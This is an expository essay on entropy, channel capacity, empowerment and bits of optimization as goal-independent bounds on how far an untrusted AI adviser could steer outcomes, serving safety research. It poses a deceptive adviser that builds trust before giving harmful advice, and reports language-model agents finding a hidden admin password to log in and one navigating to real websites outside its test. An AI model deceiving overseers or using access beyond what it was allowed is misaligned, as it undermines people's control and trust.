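# Empowerment and channel capacity as bounds on what an agent can steer

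## The question, and the information theory it needs

An agent is anything that chooses outputs and thereby affects what happens next, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, can be used to measure in bits how much an agent's outputs select among future states of the world. One such measure is empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Another, bits of optimization, measures how far an agent has pushed the outcome away from some default, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. One safety proposal is to limit the number of bits, which may keep the agent's influence over the future small whatever its goals.

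Suppose an adviser that nobody fully trusts can send a single message from a printed list of 1,024, and has no other way to affect anything. Someone at the other end looks up the message and decides what to do. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no decisions, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so the adviser has 10 bits of output. Those 10 bits trivially limit the number of different messages. It is much harder to tell whether they also limit the outcomes that the adviser can bring about, where an outcome is the later state of the world in as much detail as the analysis records.

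### Why a limit that ignores goals is attractive

People usually decide whether to trust an adviser by working out what it wants, but they have to infer this from its conduct. Suppose an adviser has answered 200 questions well. It may want to help, or it may be building a reputation so that people will follow its bad advice when that would benefit it most. The record supports both hypotheses equally, and another 200 good answers would not separate them as long as the second kind of adviser can tell that it should keep waiting. Asking the adviser what it wants would not help, because both kinds would give the same reply. Looking inside it might work, if anyone knew which features of its workings amounted to wanting something.

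We can limit an agent's output without knowing its goals. Goals affect the world only through the policy they lead to, where a policy is a rule for choosing outputs. If a statement holds for every policy the agent could follow, it holds for every goal the agent could have, including goals that nobody thought to check for and goals that have recently changed. People rely on a fuse in much the same way. It cuts the current at 13 amps whichever appliance is at fault, so the electrician who fits it doesn't need to know how the appliances work.

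A bound that applies to every policy also limits the helpful ones. If it prevents a hostile adviser from making a disaster much more likely, it also prevents a friendly adviser from making a rescue much more likely.

### Measuring a choice

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, began by setting aside what messages mean. For the engineer, he wrote, the message is "one selected from a set of possible messages", and the equipment has to work for any of them. The adviser's list could hold weather forecasts or surgical instructions, and the count would come out the same. Shannon measured the selection by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, partly because logarithms make separate choices add up. A second adviser with its own list of 1,024 brings the number of possible pairs to 1,048,576 and the number of bits to 20. (On the teletype of Shannon's day each symbol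 was one of 32 and so carried 5 bits. The adviser's entire allowance is two keystrokes.)

When some messages are likelier than others, the bare number of possibilities overstates the uncertainty. Entropy corrects for this. It is the average uncertainty of a random variable $X$, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who always guesses heads is usually right. A choice among 1,024 equally likely messages has an entropy of 10 bits, and Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove that no other probabilities for those messages give a higher entropy. They illustrate the formula with the game of Twenty Questions. Suppose there are four possible answers, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A player who always asks about the likeliest remaining answer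 needs 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy, while a player who first splits the answers into two pairs always needs two.

Entropy depends on the probabilities, and hence on what an observer already knows. If the adviser always sends message 7 and everybody knows it, its output has zero entropy. Shannon gave the example of a machine that prints the digits of π. Nobody needs a channel to receive them, because a second machine could compute the same digits at the receiving end.

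A limit on entropy is weaker than a limit on the number of messages. Capping the output at $k$ bits allows at most $2^k$ different outputs, so the entropy cannot exceed $k$ bits. But an output with low entropy can still take many different values. An adviser that stays silent 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from a million messages, has an output entropy of about 0.03 bits.

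Comparing two distributions takes another quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log-ratio between distributions $P$ and $Q$, with the average taken under $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If $P$ is the nine-in-ten coin and $Q$ is a fair one, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping them gives 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Like a distance, though, it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, which MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* prove from the convexity of $x\log x$.

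Polyanskiy and Wu treat KL divergence as a measure of how far a belief has moved. If someone gives an event probability $p$ and then sees it happen, their belief has moved by $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The adviser that always sends message 7 is perfectly predictable, so its output has zero entropy, but its KL divergence from an adviser that picks its message uniformly at random is 10 bits. Readers therefore need to know whether a given "10 bits" refers to entropy or KL divergence.

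### What gets through a channel

An agent's output matters only if something responds to it. A channel is a rule that gives the probability $p(y|x)$ of each possible result $y$ for each input $x$. For example, a light switch with a loose contact is a channel in which the lamp does what the switch indicates 99 times in 100 and the opposite otherwise. The two extremes are also channels: a sound contact, where the lamp always follows the switch, and a cut wire, where the lamp's state is independent of the switch.

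Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Here $H(X|Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once someone knows $Y$. The two differences are always equal, so an observer learns as much about the switch from seeing the lamp as about the lamp from seeing the switch. Suppose a fair coin toss determines the switch setting. Before looking at the lamp, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the switch. After looking, 0.081 bits remain because there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fault. The mutual information is therefore 0.919 bits.

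Shannon worked through this case for a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with an error rate of 1 in 100. The line transmits 919 bits a second. Subtracting the ten errors expected each second would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which ten symbols are wrong. Shannon showed the mistake with a line so noisy that the received symbols have nothing to do with the sent ones. Half of them still match by chance, so subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

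Mutual information is also the KL divergence of the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ from the one they would have if they were independent with the same marginal distributions. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

So far the numbers depend on how someone works the switch. If it is up nine times in ten, the mutual information falls from 0.919 bits to about 0.41, because the lamp's state is then mostly predictable in advance. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case:

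$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The faulty switch adds 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the lamp whatever the input, so $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - 0.081$. The lamp has two states, so its entropy is at most 1 bit, and setting the switch by a fair coin flip reaches that maximum. The capacity is therefore 0.919 bits. If the error rate were one half, the capacity would be zero.

Capacity is relevant to an agent with unknown goals because it is a maximum over every way of choosing the input, so it does not depend on the sender's habits or wishes. Shannon proved that, over many uses of a channel, suitable coding can carry information at any rate below capacity with an arbitrarily small chance of error, and that no coding can do so at a higher rate. This theorem does not apply directly to the adviser, which sends only one message, but capacity still limits the mutual information for a single use.

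One more result concerns what happens further down the line. Suppose $X$ affects $Y$, $Y$ affects $Z$, and $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. The data processing inequality then states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Xie's lecture slides for a course at Duke University summarize the data processing inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". If a second faulty switch copies the state of the first lamp, again with one error in 100, the 0.919 bits that reached the first lamp fall to about 0.86 at the second. If a cautious reader sorts all 1,024 of the adviser's messages into "act" and "do nothing", and remembers only which group a message fell into, at most 1 bit gets through.

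The proof, which MIT OpenCourseWare gives, is short. Write the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)$$

The term $I(X;Z|Y)$ is the information that $Z$ adds about $X$ once $Y$ is known. It is zero because we assume that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. The term $I(X;Y|Z)$ cannot be negative, so $I(X;Y)$ is at least as large as $I(X;Z)$. If there were a second path from $X$ to $Z$, the theorem would not apply.

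Applied to the adviser, the inequality gives a first, modest result. Let $G$ stand for the adviser's aims, $M$ for its message and $W$ for the outcome. Suppose that the adviser picks its message without observing the world, and that the world then responds to the message plus chance events unconnected with the adviser. Then

$$I(G;W) \le I(M;W) \le H(M) \le 10 \text{ bits}$$

However long historians study the outcome, they can learn on average at most 10 bits from it about what the adviser wanted. This limits the adviser's influence, but only as an average over aims and outcomes. A safety guarantee needs a statement about single events, such as the probability of one particular disaster.

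### The argument

In the following argument for such a guarantee, a "random output" is chosen from the permitted outputs with equal probability and without regard to the state of the world.

1. The agent affects the world only through the counted output, which is the output that a designer has listed and limited.
2. Over the whole period of interest, the counted output takes at most $2^k$ different values.
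3. The agent therefore selects among at most $2^k$ distributions of outcomes, and it can raise the probability of any event by at most a factor of $2^k$ over random output.
4. Disaster is rare enough under random output that a factor of $2^k$ leaves it rare.

Conclusion: the agent cannot steer the world to disaster, whatever it wants.

In symbols, the third premise has it that for every policy $\pi$ and every event $E$,

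$$P_\pi(E) \le 2^k \, P_{\text{random}}(E)$$

For the adviser, $k$ is 10 and the factor is 1,024. If a message drawn by lottery would lead to disaster with a probability of one in a billion, then no adviser, however clever or malicious, could raise that probability above about one in a million. "Cannot" in the conclusion is shorthand for an upper bound of this kind. If the lottery would lead to disaster once in 1,024 draws, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out, so "rare enough" in the fourth premise has to mean far rarer than one in $2^k$.

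A proof can settle only the third premise, which is mathematical, because the other three describe an actual adviser, the people who read its messages and the world they live in. All four are tested below.

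## Empowerment: the capacity from actions to future states

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 for animals and robots that have no particular task but still need to tell good situations from bad ones. Other things being equal, people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues, who give this example, put the preference down to preparedness: the owner has more options. Klyubin and his co-authors measured options in bits, as the capacity from actions to sensor readings. If $A_t$ is the action at time $t$ and $S_{t+1}$ is the sensor reading one step later, empowerment is

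$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t; S_{t+1})$$

Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions have no effect that it can sense. The adviser with 1,024 messages has at most 10 bits of empowerment, and has all 10 only if its later sensor readings always reveal which message it sent.

The probabilities $p(s|a)$ in this channel must describe what happens when someone sets the action from outside. If an adviser writes "rain" only before wet days, its messages correlate strongly with the weather. But making the adviser write "rain" on a random day would not change the weather, so the adviser has no empowerment over it.

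An action's effect usually depends on the situation, so Salge and colleagues also define empowerment in a particular state $r$, as the maximum of $I(A;S|r)$. Suppose that in half of all houses the lamp is on when the switch is up, and in the other half it is on when the switch is down. In any one house the switch gives 1 bit of control over the lamp. Across all the houses, the lamp is on in half of them whichever way the switch points, so the capacity of the averaged channel is zero. Merging states in this way can lower the average empowerment but never raise it.

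### Several steps, with and without feedback

Many actions matter only in combination, so the definition extends to $n$ steps. The agent commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start, and the sensor reading comes at the end:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\, S_{t+n})$$

Klyubin and his colleagues first tested empowerment in a maze where an agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Nothing in the maze is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of end states the agent can reach and tell apart. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, or 11.6 bits. On open floor those sequences end on only 61 different squares, so the five-step empowerment is 5.9 bits. From a corner the agent can reach 21 squares, so its empowerment is 4.4 bits.

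Most agents look where they are going. When later actions can respond to earlier results, ordinary mutual information no longer measures the agent's influence, because the actions also carry information about events that the agent merely reacted to. James Massey's directed information (1990) avoids this by counting forwards in time. At each step it adds only what the actions so far reveal about the new state, beyond what the earlier states had already revealed:

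$$I(A_{1:T}\to S_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define closed-loop empowerment as the maximum of this sum over every rule by which an agent could choose its next action from the history so far. They also give a ceiling. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions available at each step,

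$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{closed}} \le T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$$

In this model, the next state depends on the past only through the current state and the newest action. Each step can therefore add no more bits than the entropy of the newest action, which is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$. For an adviser that sends one of its 1,024 messages every day for 30 days and watches the results, the ceiling is 300 bits.

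Open-loop empowerment, with the action sequence fixed in advance, can never exceed closed-loop empowerment over the same history. The gap can be small even when feedback makes the difference between complete control of an outcome and none. Suppose a door is randomly fitted with one of three equally likely locks, each opened by a different key. An agent that sees the lock before choosing a key can decide whether the door opens, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that must choose its key beforehand opens the door one time in three whichever key it chooses, so it has no empowerment over the door. But if the outcome also records which lock was fitted, the second agent has 0.918 bits, because anyone who knows the lock and sees whether the door opened learns something about the key. The first agent still has 1 bit, so seeing the lock adds only 0.08 bits on this fuller record.

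### What an agent could do, and what it does

Like any capacity, empowerment does not depend on how the agent usually acts. The distribution that attains the maximum generally involves picking actions at random, but it is used to score a situation and is not the agent's policy. The adviser that always sends message 7 may still have 10 bits of empowerment, because it could have sent any of the others.

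Taking the maximum also keeps duplicate actions from lowering the measured value. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the mutual information between action and outcome is only about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit for information measured with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The capacity is about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, which is right for an agent with two distinct options.

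This example also matters for the argument about output limits. Under random output, state 2 has a probability of 1/100, and an agent that wants it can make it certain. This raises the state's probability by a factor of 100, although the empowerment is only one bit and $2^1 = 2$. The argument's third premise therefore needs the number of outputs, and replacing $k$ with the empowerment would give a false bound.

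### Computing the capacity

Someone who knows $p(s|a)$ for every action can find the best input distribution with an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972.

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each outcome then is: $p(s)=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s|a)$.
3. Score each action by the KL divergence of its own outcomes from that overall mixture: $d(a)=\sum_s p(s|a)\log_2\frac{p(s|a)}{p(s)}$.
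4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$, rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1, and go back to step 2.

The average score, $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$, is the mutual information at that round. The update shifts probability from actions whose outcome distributions resemble the mixture to actions with more distinctive outcomes.

Take a stiff door that opens half the time when the agent pushes it and never opens when the agent waits. With even odds of pushing and waiting, it ends up open a quarter of the time. Waiting always leaves it shut, an outcome with probability 3/4, so waiting scores $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$. Pushing scores $\tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.25)+\tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.75) = 0.208$. Multiplying the two probabilities of 0.5 by $2^{0.415}$ and $2^{0.208}$ gives 0.667 for waiting and 0.577 for pushing. After rescaling, the probability of pushing is 0.464. The next rounds go the same way:

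| Round | Probability of pushing | Score for pushing | Score for waiting | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The probabilities stop changing once the scores are equal, and the capacity is 0.322 bits. The capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the highest current score, so these two values give a rough estimate before the probabilities converge.

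For the agent with 100 actions, the algorithm finishes in one round. The odd action leads to an outcome whose overall probability is 0.01, so step 4 multiplies that action's probability by 100. It multiplies the probability of each of the other 99 actions by only 1/0.99. The odd action then has the same weight as the other 99 combined, and the capacity is 1 bit.

Step 1 has to give every action a nonzero probability, because an action that starts at zero stays there. This requires much more computation over several time steps. Five actions make 9,765,625 different sequences of length ten, and Jung and colleagues note that the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

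### Choices that change the number

Two people can correctly compute different values for the same agent's empowerment, because the definition leaves several choices to them.

Measuring empowerment requires deciding what counts as the outcome. Klyubin and his co-authors used the agent's own sensor readings, which suit a quantity meant to guide the agent but are less suitable for a safety limit. If an adviser never observes the effects of its message, its sensed empowerment is zero, even if the message started a war. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) calls the sensor version observation empowerment and the version that uses the actual state of the world state empowerment. When the final sensor reading depends on the actions only through the final state of the world, observation empowerment cannot exceed state empowerment, by the data processing inequality.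 A bound on influence therefore has to use the actual state.

Empowerment also depends on which sensor readings are counted. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a small maze in which an agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm holds cheese, the other gives a shock, and the cue shows which is which. An agent that enters an arm gets the same cheese or the same shock from then on, whatever it does, so its empowerment there is 0 bits. At the start, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, entering an arm or visiting the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. These figures hold only because the analysis left the agent's position out of its observations. In a standard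 software version of the maze, the agent also observes its position, so each action leads to different observations and empowerment is at its maximum from the first step.

The outcome can also be the final state or the whole path to it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a board of seven switches on which a person may flip one switch, or none, at each of three steps. There are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, so the empowerment over the whole path is 9 bits. Those histories lead to only 64 final arrangements, which makes 6 bits for anyone who looks at the board only at the end. (None of the person's goals depends on a switch, a complaint that goal-based measures of power, discussed later, are meant to answer.)

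A longer horizon gives the agent more action sequences to choose from, but also more time to fall into a state where its actions make no difference. Jung and colleagues give an example with two actions per step and a trap that the agent cannot leave. Over five steps, most of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap. Under uniformly random sequences, the effective number of choices in one state falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, while the capacity still corresponds to 2 choices because some sequence still avoids the trap. Daubt and Redder (2026) also found that the choice of horizon affects the result in *C-STEP*, which uses empowerment to keep mobile robots away from obstacles. If the horizon is too long, every simulated path hits something, and if it is too short, the empowerment value carries little information. They set it to the time the robot needs to stop from full speed.

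Without noise, empowerment can grow without limit as outcomes are recorded more finely. Suppose an agent can slide a marker to any point on a one-metre rail, with no error. Recording the marker's position to the nearest centimetre gives about 100 outcomes, or 6.6 bits. Recording it to the nearest millimetre gives about 1,000 outcomes, or 10 bits, and each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits. With unlimited precision the capacity is infinite, because the decimal places of a single position could encode any amount of information. Noise in real sensors and motors keeps empowerment finite, but in a noiseless model the modeller has to add noise or fix a grid. Takahashi and Hayashi ask anyone who compares systems to report the resolution and hold it constant.

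Daubt and Redder replace the infinite capacity with the logarithm of the volume of states that the agent can reach. This ranks situations sensibly. For example, a robot moving fast towards a wall scores lower than one standing still because it can reach less free space. But the logarithm of a volume depends on the units, so it cannot serve as a count of distinguishable outcomes. Measuring an area in square centimetres instead of square metres adds 13.3 bits, and an area below one square metre has a negative score in square metres.

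Limiting the agent to a finite list of outputs removes the infinity without any of this. Jung and colleagues point out that when an agent has a finite number of actions and each leads to a different point in a noiseless continuous world, empowerment is always at its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions. Empowerment then can't be used to tell situations apart, so they add a little noise to their simulations. The maximum is still useful as a safety limit. The adviser with 1,024 messages has at most 10 bits of empowerment, however finely the outcome is recorded and however far ahead anyone looks.

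### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

The calculation also needs the probability of each future state given each action. Wilson and colleagues call the result objective empowerment if these are the real probabilities, and subjective empowerment if they are the agent's beliefs. An adviser that wrongly thinks nobody opens its letters has zero subjective empowerment and perhaps 10 bits of objective empowerment. A passenger who believes that pressing a disconnected button closes the lift doors has subjective empowerment through that button but no objective empowerment.

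Neither figure accounts for what the agent wants. Wilson and colleagues borrow an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball at his feet could kick it almost anywhere, so his potential empowerment is high. But in front of an open goal he will always shoot, so his actual empowerment, computed over the actions he might really choose, is small. Wilson and colleagues use the term "true empowerment" for what an agent can really do, given its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but admit that they have no working definition of it.

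Actual empowerment is an odd measure of power. In the maze with the cue, an agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. Its actual empowerment is zero throughout because it never does anything else, yet it gets the cheese every time. A limit meant to hold for every goal must use potential empowerment and the real probabilities.

### Estimates for language-model agents

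Researchers can rarely compute a capacity outside small simulations, because they do not know what every action would lead to. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated something more accessible. Their agents are language models that read a description of their surroundings and reply with an action in text. Effective empowerment, as they define it, is the mutual information between an agent's next action and a later state while the agent follows its own policy $\pi$, averaged over the states it visits:

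$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(A_t;\,S_*\mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $S_*$ is the state a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

One way to estimate how much an action reveals about the future is to count how often each action in each state led to each later state. This works poorly with text, because two differently worded descriptions of the same grid square count as different states. Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, therefore converts each text into a list of numbers, using a pretrained encoder that gives similar texts similar numbers. It then trains networks to pick the real later observation out of a batch that also contains observations from other runs, once from the current observation alone and once from the current observation and the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores for the real later observation. Each training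 objective is a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between the scores is not a bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

To test the method, Song and colleagues used a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, both small enough for counting to work. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counted values was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they reworded the observations in the grid world, counting was typically off by 0.30 bits and EELMA by 0.05. Deleting the instruction to reason before acting cut the agents' effective empowerment in the grid world from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although their available moves stayed the same. Song and colleagues also used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate a theoretical maximum for these games. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents fell further below that maximum and earned less reward.

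The next experiments used WebArena, a set of mock websites that includes a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Average effective empowerment for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, all OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 bits depending on the model and the site. On three of the four sites, agents with higher estimates also tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relation, and the correlation across all sites pooled was only 0.39. Some high estimates did not reflect skill. In 40% of its runs on the forum, a Qwen model navigated to real websites outside the test, which inflated its estimate. In a customer-service test where hardly any model succeeded, the smallest models had the highest estimates because they made up invalid commands and received a variety of error messages.

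In an experiment closer to safety concerns, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages and hid the password elsewhere on the site. GPT-4o found it and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the model typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. Empowerment cannot be negative, so the minus sign is estimation error, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a monitor could flag such moments without a list of what to look for.

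The estimate of 0.71 bits is not an upper bound on what the agents could have done. A command of ten lower-case letters can take $26^{10}$ values, or 47 bits, so the upper bound implied by their output was far higher. The estimate also covers only one action at a time, while a successful run on these sites took between 13 and 22 steps on average. It depends on variety in the agents' behaviour, which the researchers produced by giving them many different tasks. An agent that pursued a single goal in the same way every time would score zero, however completely it achieved that goal. Song and colleagues add that their measure leaves out indirect influence on what other agents believe and decide, which is the only kind of influence an adviser has. Finding a true upper bound would require knowing what follows from actions the agents never took, which a record of their runs does not show.

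## Bits of optimization: how far outcomes are pushed from a default

A grandmaster and a beginner given the same chess position have the same legal moves, so they have the same empowerment over the position one move later. But the grandmaster will win more often, and bits of optimization are meant to measure this difference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, started from a ranking of outcomes, which stands for the agent's preferences. His measure takes the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and then the negative logarithm of that share:

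$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4 and the agent achieves 2 bits of optimization. The best outcome would be worth 3 bits and the worst 0. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because many targets make up an extremely small share of the possible outcomes. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

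Counting the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved treats all outcomes as equally likely by default. The blog post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces this share with the default probability of doing at least as well, so 2 bits means that probability was one in four. If an action has uncertain results, the post averages the bits over them.

Another version compares whole distributions and needs no ranking. If $P_\pi$ is the distribution of outcomes under the agent's policy and $P_0$ is the default distribution, the number of bits is the KL divergence

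$$D(P_\pi\,\|\,P_0)$$

The two versions can disagree, as they do for these five agents, which all face the same eight equally likely outcomes:

| What the agent brings about | Average bits by ranking | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best outcome | 3 | 3 |
| Always the second best | 2 | 3 |
| Either of the best two, with equal chances | 2.5 | 2 |
| Always the worst | 0 | 3 |
| Any of the eight, with equal chances | 1.09 | 0 |

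The last agent has changed nothing, yet its ranking score averages 1.09 bits, because every outcome except the worst scores above zero. KL divergence gives it 0 bits, but gives 3 bits to the agent that always ends up with the worst outcome. KL divergence is therefore a strange measure of skill, but it suits a safety limit better, because the limit has to cover different agents and one agent's worst outcome may be another's best.

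If an agent makes an event certain, the KL divergence is at least $\log_2(1/P_0)$ bits, where $P_0$ is now the event's default probability. Guaranteeing one of the best two outcomes therefore takes at least 2 bits, and making a one-in-a-billion disaster certain takes at least about 30. KL divergence also cannot grow as effects pass along a chain, as proved below.

### Comparison with empowerment

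| | Empowerment | Yudkowsky's measure | KL divergence from a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential or achieved? | Potential | Achieved | Achieved |
| Needs a ranking? | No | Yes | No |
| Needs a default? | No | Yes | Yes |

Unlike empowerment, both counts of optimization depend on what the agent actually does.

The mutual information between outcomes and the messages of the adviser that always sends message 7 is zero, because neither ever varies. But if each of the 1,024 messages leads to a different outcome, and message 7 leads to the one the adviser likes best, the adviser has achieved 10 bits of optimization by either count, because a message drawn at random would produce that outcome only once in 1,024 draws. Similarly, the footballer in front of an open goal has little actual empowerment, according to Wilson and colleagues, but if a kick in a random direction would go in one time in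 32, his goal is worth 5 bits.

Suppose someone chooses one of 1,024 shades of paint for a garden fence, which gives her 10 bits of empowerment over the fence. The KL divergence from random choice is zero if she picks a shade by lottery and 10 bits if she always picks the same green. But a neighbour who does not care about the colour ranks all the fences equally, so any shade achieves 0 bits by the neighbour's ranking. An agent can therefore have high empowerment without having optimized anything that anybody cares about.

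Empowerment is an exact limit on the KL count for one default, the mixture of outcomes that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges to. At convergence, no action scores higher than the capacity, so a blind policy cannot push the outcome further from this default than the agent's empowerment. In this default, the stiff door is open a fifth of the time.

From any other default, at least one action is further away. Jung and colleagues' agent has 100 actions, only one of which leads to state 2. Reaching that state is 1 bit away from an even mixture of the two states, but 6.6 bits away from the results of choosing actions uniformly at random.

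### Choosing the default

An adviser might have nothing to report on most days and send message 7 to say so. Suppose an analyst takes this habit as the default, with a 99% chance of message 7 and the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other 1,023 messages. Sending any one of those then counts as 16.6 bits, although 10 bits are enough to specify any message on the list. If the default is that the adviser always sends message 7, any other message counts as infinitely many bits, because its default probability is zero. A cap on the number of outputs therefore limits the KL count only for some defaults, which is why the argument's third premise compares the agent with random output. That comparison is harder to make in practice, because people usually know what happens when an adviser behaves as usual but seldom know what would happen if it chose its messages at random.

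Yudkowsky described how people shift the default without noticing. A solution that is obvious to humans seems to need hardly any optimization, even if a chimpanzee could never find it, because people measure from human ability instead of random guessing. He also discussed Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could attribute all its victories to the single task of writing the program, but if the default is random play, the program adds new bits of optimization in every game.

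In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that finding the right default "seems to me to be the entire problem". The reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as far more bits of optimization. A taco is also easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default can reflect this only if somebody already knows how hard tacos are to get in each place. This is a serious objection to using the measure for ability or effort. It matters less for a safety limit, because a disaster is just as bad when it is easy to cause.

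Another reader objected that the measure depends on the observer's knowledge. Someone who wrote an optimization program and knows where it will end up is not surprised by the result, so the program would seem to stop being an optimizer. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of optimization, replied that the probabilities should come from the hypothesis that no optimizer is present. The programmer does not believe this hypothesis but can still calculate how surprising the result would be if it were true. This answers the objection, but the programmer must then imagine the world without the program, and there may be several ways to do that.

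Some systems move up a ranking without any help, and Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) corrects for this in two steps. Relative optimization is the bits of the final state minus the bits of the starting state, so the agent gets no credit for a good start. Counterfactual optimization then subtracts the average change over a set of other starting conditions. Suppose a patient goes in a week from the worst of eight equally likely states of health to the second best, a gain of 2 bits. If patients gain an average of 1.75 bits in a week without treatment, the counterfactual optimization is 0.25 bits. The analyst still has to choose which patients to average over.

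### Dividing up the outcomes

Yudkowsky's original count also changes when somebody describes the same outcomes in more detail. Splitting the worst of the eight outcomes into nine variants gives 16 outcomes, so the second best is worth 3 bits instead of 2, although the agent has done nothing differently. Using default probabilities fixes this, because the nine variants share the worst outcome's original one-eighth chance.

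KL divergence can still rise when outcomes are recorded in more detail, but it cannot fall. An agent that always brings about the second best of eight outcomes has a divergence of 3 bits. If the record also includes the quarter of the day, and the agent always acts so that the outcome happens in the morning, the divergence is 5 bits. If the agent leaves the timing to chance, it stays at 3. The extra 2 bits are real in the sense that the agent did fix the timing, whether or not anyone cares about it.

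Even when the count of bits uses default probabilities, it grows with the number of ways things could have gone worse. A caretaker who likes to set combination locks to zero achieves about 10 bits with a three-dial lock and 20 bits with a six-dial one, for nearly the same effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure mostly reflected the size of the problem space and left out the number of attempts. The complaint is fair if the bits are meant to measure efficiency. Altair's draft addresses a different part of the complaint by reserving "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, whereas Yudkowsky used the term for the total.

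### Rankings fitted afterwards

Someone could choose the ranking after seeing the result. If 30 coin tosses produce a jumble of heads and tails, ranking that exact sequence first gives the coin 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky raised this problem and answered it with a test based on description length: stating what an agent wants and how capable it is should shorten the total description of what happens. An arbitrary sequence of 30 tosses takes 30 bits to specify, so saying the coin wanted that sequence saves nothing. If all 30 tosses land heads, and "it wants heads" takes 10 bits, the description is 20 bits shorter.

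Yudkowsky added that there must be no better explanation that doesn't involve goals. The run of heads has such an explanation, because a two-headed coin would also produce it. An observer who does not know what an agent wants must use some of the evidence to infer its preferences, and can test them only on the rest. If the first 15 tosses suggest a preference for heads, the next 15 can confirm or refute it.

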